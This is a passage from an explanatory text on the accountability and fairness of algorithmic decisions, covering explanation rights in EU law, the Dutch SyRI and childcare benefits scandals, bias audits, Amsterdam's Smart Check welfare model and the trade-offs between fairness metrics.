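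A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose when they relied on information from an outside source. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that when a lender refuses a borrower because of her rental history, her rights therefore depend on how the lender got the record.

### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, people can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes how scholars disagreed over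 whether people had a right to an explanation or only a more limited right to be informed.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores to banks, and it argued that only the bank makes a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges relied on evidence that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". They also wanted to close a gap in protection, because otherwise the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

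In the next case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

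In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman whose credit a company had scored automatically had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, might be enough.

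Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that the information was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the judges in Loomis let the company keep its formula secret and required a warning with the score.

Under the ruling, the applicant must rely on others to find out whether an explanation is true. An expert in the Austrian case had wanted the company to hand over its formula, the applicant's value for each factor and a list of scores from the surrounding year, so that the applicant could check whether the company's account was consistent. A short explanation in plain language is easier to understand but gives her much less to check.

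Newer laws extend these rights. The GDPR's restriction covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might escape it by having an employee play a real part in each decision. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, borrowers can ask for an explanation and a human review of the decision if the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a person also plays a part. The EU's AI Act provides a similar right for many high-risk systems. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

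### The Dutch fraud model

Governments keep secrets too. The Dutch system SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) combined public bodies' records, from 17 categories of data allowed by law, to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. According to the government, the model gave people points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs, and flagged anyone above a cut-off. A flag could stay on file for two years, and nobody had to tell the person.

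Civil society groups and two individuals sued. The government refused to reveal the model or its warning signs because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It insisted that SyRI was a simple decision tree, but gave the judges no way to check. The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that fighting fraud could justify interfering with people's privacy. But it found SyRI too opaque and hard to verify to justify the interference, partly because people had no way to defend themselves against a flag. Its summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, states that the legislation has no binding effect.

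The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background, though they did not find that it discriminated. Without seeing the model, they could not tell whether the safeguards were adequate, and they counted this against the government. Fear that people would game a fraud model might justify hiding it from the public, but it doesn't explain why the government couldn't show the model to the judges in confidence. Amsterdam later disclosed its own welfare-fraud model to outsiders.

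### Seeing a system and changing it

*Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, argues that people too easily equate seeing a system with understanding and governing it. It lists ten limitations of transparency, the most important here being that disclosure changes little if those who receive it have no power. Even if SafeRent had sent Mary Louis a perfect explanation of her score, the management company would still have replied that it did not accept appeals. An organisation can also bury the important facts in a mass of documents, and a system may change after someone has inspected it.

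Defenders of transparency reply that nobody can contest a decision without knowing something about it. The CJEU reasoned this way in the Dun & Bradstreet case, describing the main purpose of the information as letting people state their view and challenge the result. But many explanations serve this purpose badly. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) imagines a woman who is refused a loan because of her short credit history and high debts relative to her income. She understands the reasons but can't tell whether her data are right, whether a change would alter the outcome, or how the lender treated similar people. The paper proposes a right to test the system with changed inputs, which would not require the company to reveal the model. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise argues that counterfactuals need additional procedures before people can use them to contest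 decisions.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) explains what would give someone grounds to challenge a decision. Suppose a lender's model refuses a woman a loan, and her file lists debts of $18,000 when she can prove she owes $8,000. The error alone doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, because the model might have refused her with the correct figure too. If she can also enter the correct figure and see the model approve her, she has shown that the refusal was a mistake. She therefore needs both her own data and limited access to the model. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will give bank customers access to their own data and a way to correct errors when AI contributes to a refusal, according to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

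The same paper proposes that companies tell people how much equally good models disagree about them. If 98 of 100 such models would refuse an applicant, the lender's choice of model hardly mattered. If only 55 would, she can argue that the refusal was close to arbitrary. The company would have to select these models at random and without regard to her details, since otherwise it could pick models that gave the same result as its own.

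However, some challenges can proceed without disclosure. The people who sued over SyRI never saw the model, and they won largely because the government refused to show it to anyone.

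## Who answers for a harmful decision?

In 2020, the year a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, Dutch investigators were uncovering a far more damaging case at the tax office, which also pays childcare benefits. The office had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over many years. A risk model flagged many of the families, but officials, managers, ministers and legislators all contributed to the harm.

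### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for the richest families to 96 percent for the poorest. The tax office pays it in advance and reclaims any overpayment later. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk classification model that the office adopted in 2013 to check applications. The developers compared past applications that had turned out to be correct with those that had turned out to be incorrect. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who had no information about why the score was high.

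Payments stopped as soon as the model selected a family. The official asked for more evidence, often without saying what was missing, and could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. The office could reclaim everything if a signature was missing or the family had not paid its own contribution in full.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year. A poor family receives €11,520 in benefits and pays the other €480. If it failed to pay part of that €480, it could have to repay the full €11,520. A rich family receives €4,000, so that is the most it could owe. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the office automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused repayment in instalments. Families lost their homes, and some parents lost custody of their children. Managers also had a reason to be harsh, because the money recovered had to cover the cost of fraud detection.

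The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed data on everyone who received the benefit in 2014 and 2018. In an article for Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, it reports odds ratios for people of foreign descent compared with people of Dutch descent:

| Process | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection by a rule for large, high-risk benefits | 5.60 | 3.52 |
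| Investigation by CAF, an anti-fraud team | 16.10 | Programme cancelled |
| Finding of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |

Odds are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected. If the model selected 1 percent of people of Dutch descent in 2014, a ratio of 8.39 means it selected about 7.8 percent of people of foreign descent. These ratios don't adjust for income or other differences between the groups, so they can't show how much of the gap came from the citizenship question. The Institute treated them as grounds for presuming indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. The tax office would then have to rebut that presumption.

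The anti-fraud team had the highest ratio, so the model was neither the only source of the disparity nor the worst. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaians, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Amnesty International does not blame the model for all the harm, and better software would not have changed the repayment rules.

Several public bodies noticed the problem early but could not force the tax office to change. In 2016 and 2017, four of them warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The press took up the affair in 2018. In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the office had discriminated against parents with dual nationality. In May 2018 the office still held records of a second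 nationality for 1.4 million people, four years after it should have deleted them, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

Individual officials faced few consequences. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022, the second time for a blacklist of 270,000 people (AP, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). Both fines came out of public money. By May 2022 the government had acknowledged institutional racism at the office but had dismissed nobody over the scandal (DutchNews.nl, 2022). *Tax office knew about ethnic profiling; no criminal consequences, says court* (DutchNews.nl, 2022) reported that the office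 had known for years that it selected people by nationality, despite its denials.

Compensation has gone wrong too. The state has paid 44,000 people at least €30,000 each, but the newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of them were not victims. They had qualified because the office had supposedly stopped their benefits without first sending a letter. NRC's sources, cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), said that records showed many had received letters and that ministers blocked the use of those records. The ministry replied that it could not tell how many people it had wrongly compensated without reassessing every file. The budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

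Courts are still deciding to whom the state is liable. In November 2026 the Hague District Court held it liable for harm to one mother's children. The office had reclaimed large sums from her over eight years, and the judges reasoned that it should have foreseen the effect on her children and weighed their interests. They stressed that the case was exceptional and did not make the state liable to every affected child, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*.

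### The problem of many hands

People in a system like this can easily pass responsibility to someone else. The official can point to the score, and the developers can say that the model only chose files for an official to check. Managers can cite the law, while legislators can say that the office applied it too rigidly. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

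Responsibility is harder to assign when a commercial vendor supplies the system. The Dutch tax office had its own programmers, but among vendors, SafeRent blamed landlords and Workday blames employers, though Workday may be liable as the employers' agent. Somebody also has to discover the harm first, and researchers and governments have tried to make this more likely with audits, impact assessments and human reviewers.

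### Outside audits

The best-known outside audit is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labeled each by sex and skin type. The programs misclassified less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women.

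Buolamwini and Gebru gave the companies their results before publishing them. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
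| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had improved, while the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, did about as badly as those three had in the first audit. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so the comparison can't prove that publicity caused the improvement. But if the whole industry had been getting better, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching faces, the use that most worried civil rights groups.

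This kind of audit works when outsiders can send their own test cases to a product and publish the results. Nobody could have tested the Dutch risk model this way, because parents and journalists could not get meaningful information even about its existence. The audited companies were also free to ignore the findings. A lower error rate did not show that the software was worth having, and in 2022 Microsoft decided to withdraw its tool for guessing people's sex.

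### Audits required by law

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 2023, sets out these requirements in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

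The auditor compares groups' selection rates in the same way as the four-fifths rule. If a tool advances 40 percent of white men and 26 percent of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 65 percent. The employer has to publish this figure, but the law sets no minimum, so the employer can keep using the tool. The audit covers only race and sex, so it would not reveal the age bias that applicants allege against Workday.

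*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only when a tool replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. Under the city's rules, a score that counts for no more than other factors may fall outside the law. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and those that decide they are not don't have to explain why. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, a situation the paper calls null compliance.

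The penalties also give employers little reason to publish bad results. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, though repeated violations can add up. Publishing a ratio of 65 percent, however, could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. An employer with a bad result might sensibly stop using the tool, but it might also conclude that the law doesn't apply.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed the same number and found 17 possible cases. Those cases are unproven, but the difference suggests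 that the city's review was not thorough.

The audit also criticised the handling of complaints. Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing this law anyway, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them or whether it treated others differently. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Stronger enforcement could lead employers to publish more audits, but it would not by itself require them to fix the problems those audits find.

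### Impact assessments

An impact assessment is a review of the possible harm from a system before it is put into use. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound federal departments since 2020, requires one for many systems that make or support decisions about people. The department answers a questionnaire about the decision, the data, the people affected and how easily it could reverse a mistake. The resulting score places the system in one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. The department also has to publish the assessment.

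Safeguards can lower the score. A system with 56 percent of the possible impact points falls in level III (51 to 75 percent). If the department reports enough safeguards, it can deduct 15 percent, which moves the system into level II, where software may make the final decision alone. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire that determines the score.

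In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University counted about 300 automated tools in the Canadian federal government, but the public register held only 18 assessments, so the public could read assessments for only a small minority of the tools. Some of the tools were older or outside the directive's scope, so the gap overstates how often departments broke the rule.

The Dutch tax office did not examine its model's effects on human rights before using it. An assessment would have been useful because someone would have had to explain in writing why citizenship was a risk factor. But the office kept records of dual nationality for years after it should have deleted them, and denied selecting people by nationality, so it could have completed an assessment without changing its practice. A published assessment at least gives journalists and courts a statement to check.

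### Human reviewers

Laws often rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies require of them. They tend to defer to wrong recommendations, and when they overrule a program, they often make the result worse. In experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, lay people who saw a risk score made less accurate predictions than the score alone and could not judge the score's accuracy.

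Green worries more that having a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. An agency can justify buying doubtful software by saying that an official has the last word, and then blame the official when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Dutch officials had the formal power to clear a family, but they had no explanation for the score and worked for managers who needed to recover money.

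Reviewers do better in some settings. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They had details from the caller and access to family records, so they could notice when a score made no sense. Most participants in laboratory experiments, by contrast, have only a short description and the score.

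This suggests that an appeal can provide information that routine checking doesn't. An official who approves hundreds of recommendations a week learns little that the model didn't already have, while a reviewer who hears from the person affected may learn something important. SafeRent's client would have done so if it had read Mary Louis's 16 years of good references. Green wants to put the burden on the institution rather than on the official at the end of the process. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to prove that the algorithm suits the decision and that staff can oversee it in practice, then submit this evidence to public review.

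### Colorado and the European Union

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Users also had to carry out impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it but objected that it regulated results regardless of intent, while discrimination laws usually target intentional conduct. The law never took effect, because the legislature postponed it and then replaced it with SB 26-189 in May 2026.

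| | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, SB 26-189 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination; impact assessments | Notice, correction of wrong data, human review | Risk management, data checks, logs, human oversight |
| Start date | Never took effect | January 2027 | December 2027 for hiring, credit and public benefits |

Supporters of the change considered "reasonable care" too vague to follow and the paperwork too expensive for small companies. Notice and correction are easier to understand, and each person can use them. Critics reply that the new law puts the work on people who have already been harmed. A woman who corrects a wrong debt in her file may get her loan, but she can't see from it that the lender refuses Black applicants twice as often as white ones. The older law would have made the company look for such a pattern. Other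 discrimination laws still apply in Colorado, but under them someone other than the company has to find the evidence.

The new law's human review could work as an appeal if the reviewer considers new evidence and has the authority to change the result. Green's findings suggest that little will change if the reviewer only rechecks the same score.

The EU's AI Act gives companies more duties that apply before anyone complains. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation using the system must keep logs and assign competent staff to oversee it. Public bodies and lenders must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. The Dutch model would fall under these rules, because the Act treats systems that grant, reduce or reclaim essential public benefits as high-risk.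 But most providers of hiring and credit systems assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were late, so firms would have had to comply without knowing how. Civil society groups objected that the delay would leave people affected by these systems without protection for another 16 months and rewarded companies for lobbying against the Act. The Commission was right about the standards, but the burden of the delay falls on the people affected by hiring and credit systems.

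### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US federal government has stopped using disparate-impact liability, the doctrine best suited to unintentional discrimination. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as the law allows. It directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority and to review their existing cases and rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. The Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025, and the CFPB removed it from credit rules in 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, ended its disparate-impact enforcement in August 2026.

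Supporters of the order argue that a gap between groups is not evidence of wrongdoing. Like the CFPB, they think fear of lawsuits pushes companies to balance their decisions by race. The law does not punish a gap alone, because employers can plead business necessity. But a lawsuit is expensive even for an employer that wins, so a cautious company may well try to avoid any gap.

Critics answer that a model has no intentions and that its developers seldom mean to discriminate. The health-care software that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race. A rule against intentional discrimination would probably not have covered it, but under a disparate-impact test, it would have mattered whether a better label was available. They also point out that a company that doesn't look for such gaps no longer has to worry about a federal investigation.

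Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue. States can also enforce their own laws. But private plaintiffs have much more trouble getting data than public bodies do. The Dutch human rights institute needed five months to get its first set of records, even with the tax office's cooperation. The applicants suing Workday could not get its customers' records at all.

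## How far can fairness metrics guide design?

In 2019, as the childcare benefits scandal was emerging, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. City officials wanted to prove that such a system could be fair. They ran bias tests, corrected the training data, consulted academics and Deloitte, and asked welfare recipients for their views. Smart Check still failed its live pilot in 2023.

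### Smart Check

A caseworker normally reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first screening and lead to fewer investigations, with more of them justified. It learned from 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application was "investigation-worthy". It scored applicants on 15 inputs, such as their assets and earlier benefits, but not their sex, nationality or age.

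Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, audited the model by sending tests for city staff to run on the real data. Its figures for the first version show how much the verdict depends on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
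| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted needless investigations to affect every group equally. The first model's false positive share was also almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one.

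To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whom investigators had found worth investigating and more to other non-Western applicants, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The impossibility theorems rule out equality on all the measures at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in considering such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

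In the pilot, the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding those worth investigating. The cut-off was probably too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations, but nobody has explained why the bias changed direction.

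Chance may have played a part, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 80 men and 98 women. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

The team wanted another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the Smart Check pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, who in its own tests were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff.

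### Unequal error rates under one rule

Error rates can differ between groups even when a decision-maker treats people with the same risk alike, though Smart Check's developers treated unequal errors as a fault to remove. This could happen, for example, if a city's risk estimates were exactly right and it investigated everyone with a risk of 50 percent or more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
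| People with a 60% risk, all flagged | 100 | 50 |
| People with a 20% risk, none flagged | 100 | 150 |
| Flagged, but nothing wrong | 40 | 20 |
| Not flagged, and nothing wrong | 80 | 120 |
| **False positive rate** | **40 ÷ 120 = 33%** | **20 ÷ 140 = 14%** |

Group A's rate is more than twice as high because more of its members are above the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). An error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so it depends on both the threshold and how risk is spread within the group. To bring group A's rate down to 14 percent, the city could decline to investigate 57 of the 100 people in A who have a 60 percent risk, but it would still investigate everyone in B with the same risk.

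Corbett-Davies and Goel generally prefer a single threshold based on costs and benefits. For bail, the threshold is the cost of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, judges should detain people whose risk of committing one is 50 percent or more. When costs and benefits are the same for everyone, this rule gives the best overall result. It also gives the best result for each group if the effects of crime and detention stay mostly within the defendant's own community.

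This argument requires good risk estimates, and calibration doesn't guarantee them. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores people only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to refuse reliable Black borrowers who live in risky areas. Long agrees that a decision process can be unfair because it is needlessly inaccurate. A high false positive rate for Black applicants would be a useful warning in the bank's case.

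An auditor who sees only the error rates can't tell how much of a gap comes from infra-marginality and how much from poor data. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proposes measuring how far a model's decisions depart from those made by applying a single threshold to people's true risks. In the example, letting off the 57 people would change 14 percent of the 400 decisions, but calculating that figure requires the true risks, which nobody knows outside an invented example.

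A single threshold isn't always right. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detention might do more harm in one community than in another, and that a college might set different standards because a diverse student body benefits everyone.

### Errors in the label

Most error rates compare a model's decisions with the label, so a wrong label can hide a disparity. Suppose Amsterdam has 100 honest applicants in each of two groups. Investigators wrongly find fault with 5 in the first group and 20 in the second, and the model flags all of these people plus 10 other honest applicants in each group. According to the records, the model wrongly flagged 10 people in each group, but it actually wrongly flagged 15 in the first and 30 in the second.

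Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, approach this as a problem of measurement. Nobody can observe creditworthiness or the risk of crime directly, so a developer infers it from something recorded. Social scientists have long had tests for whether such a substitute works. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper about using language models to grade text, lists several of the tests that Jacobs and Wallach adapted. Here they are as questions about Amsterdam's label:

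| Test | Question about "investigation-worthy" |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Would two officials label the same application alike? |
| Content validity | Does the label cover everything the city wants to find? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other evidence, such as a second investigation? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something irrelevant, such as poor Dutch? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts, such as whether the city rejects the application? |

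The first question would have been hard to answer for Smart Check, because its whole bias analysis depended on a label that the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation.

People measure fairness indirectly, and some of the formulas they use are faulty. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) examines metrics for recommender systems, which choose the films, articles or jobs that a user sees. Some metrics fail because they divide by zero. Others appear to run from 0 (fair) to 1 (unfair) but can only produce scores in a narrower range. If the real range is 0.3 to 0.6, a score of 0.5 looks middling but is close to the worst possible. Some metrics give scores near zero however unfair the system is.

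Label errors are a reason to collect a second measure of the outcome, as researchers did with the American health-care software, but not a reason to stop comparing groups. Demographic parity also avoids the problem because it compares only the share of each group that a model selects, but it doesn't measure whether those selections were justified.

### What happens after the decision

A lender's decision can change whether someone qualifies next time. Lydia Liu and colleagues modelled this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their model, borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay and fall if they default, so a loan can leave a person worse off than a refusal would.

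Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a score and default takes away 150. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank gains $1,000 from a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, it will want at least an 80 percent chance. Lowering the cutoff to 70 percent for a disadvantaged group helps the extra borrowers, since even those at 70 percent gain 7.5 points on average. Lowering it to 50 percent to equalise approval rates harms those at 50 percent, who lose 37.5 points on average.

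Liu and colleagues proved that equal approval rates and equal opportunity can each improve a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In some settings, equal approval rates cause harm while equal opportunity does not. Experiments with American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory. The analysis covers only one round of lending.

The results can look better over a longer period. In the simulations in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), equal opportunity and demographic parity both eventually improved the two groups, although demographic parity temporarily harmed the better-off group first. The outcome depended on the starting conditions.

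Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) found in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that a bank can earn more by giving fairness some weight in its lending policy than by giving it none. The bank loses almost nothing by lending to people just below its break-even point. If enough of them repay and return with better scores, the bank's later gains can exceed that loss.

However, the bank's gain doesn't prove that borrowers benefit. If the bank measures success by the accuracy of its predictions, it can also gain when people default, because their lower scores make them easier to classify. In these simplified models, every repayment or default moves a score by a fixed amount. Still, they give developers a reason to track what happens to borrowers, even under a policy with no fairness rule, because that policy also affects borrowers later.

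### Equality that helps nobody

A lender that approves 80 percent of good payers in one group and 60 percent in another can achieve equal opportunity by rejecting a quarter of the good payers it now approves in the first group. This lowers the first group's rate to 60 percent and leaves no borrower better off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell call this levelling down and argue that many fairness methods allow it because they penalise any gap between groups, however the developer closes it. Amsterdam's measure had the same weakness, since the city could have equalised the false positive share by needlessly investigating more Dutch applicants.

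Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed minimum standards instead. A regulator could require lenders to approve at least 75 percent of good payers in every group. The lender in the example would then have to raise the second group's rate but could leave the first group's at 80 percent. Valdrighi and colleagues similarly compared a rule that minimises the gap between groups with one that minimises the burden on the worse-off group. In their model, the second rule never lowers either group's approval rate.

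A minimum standard can be expensive to meet, though, and is sometimes impossible. If a programme has 500 places, giving more of them to one group means giving fewer to another, which redistributes a benefit rather than destroying it.

### Groups inside groups

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women worse off than the average suggested. Even if the city corrected that, migrant women in certain postcodes might still suffer.

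Michael Kearns and colleagues named such hidden harm to subgroups "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The number of possible subgroups grows very quickly as traits are added. Ten yes-or-no traits give 59,049 combinations if each trait can be required, excluded or ignored, which is about 37 for every application in the Amsterdam pilot.

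Nobody can inspect so many groups one by one, so Kearns and colleagues turned the search into a contest between two programs. An auditing program looks for the subgroup with the worst disparity, a learning program adjusts the model to reduce it, and the two repeat these steps. The researchers proved that finding the worst-off subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods worked well enough in their experiments.

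Their method weights each disparity by the size of the subgroup, so a gap of 20 points for 1 percent of the population counts the same as a gap of 1 point for 20 percent. This avoids overreacting to chance differences in tiny groups, but it gives small minorities less protection. Someone still has to choose which traits the auditor may combine. Amsterdam didn't test its pilot model for bias against applicants with children, and Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag them.

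### Five abstraction traps

All these objections leave the problem inside the model, where a better formula or more data might help. Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues made a broader criticism in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Computer scientists usually divide a system into parts and improve each part separately. Selbst and colleagues argued that fairness depends on the people and institutions around the software, which this method leaves out. They described five "traps", illustrated here with Amsterdam:

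| Trap | What the designer overlooks | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The rest of the system in which the decision takes place | What investigators do to people after a flag |
| Portability | Differences between the setting a tool came from and the one it enters | Training on past investigations, then scoring all new applicants |
| Formalism | The parts of fairness that a formula can't express | Whether the city should profile applicants at all |
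| Ripple effect | How people change their behaviour around the tool | Officials who might, as one advocate feared, "hide themselves behind digital walls" |
| Solutionism | The possibility that software is the wrong remedy | Spending the money on personal contact with recipients |

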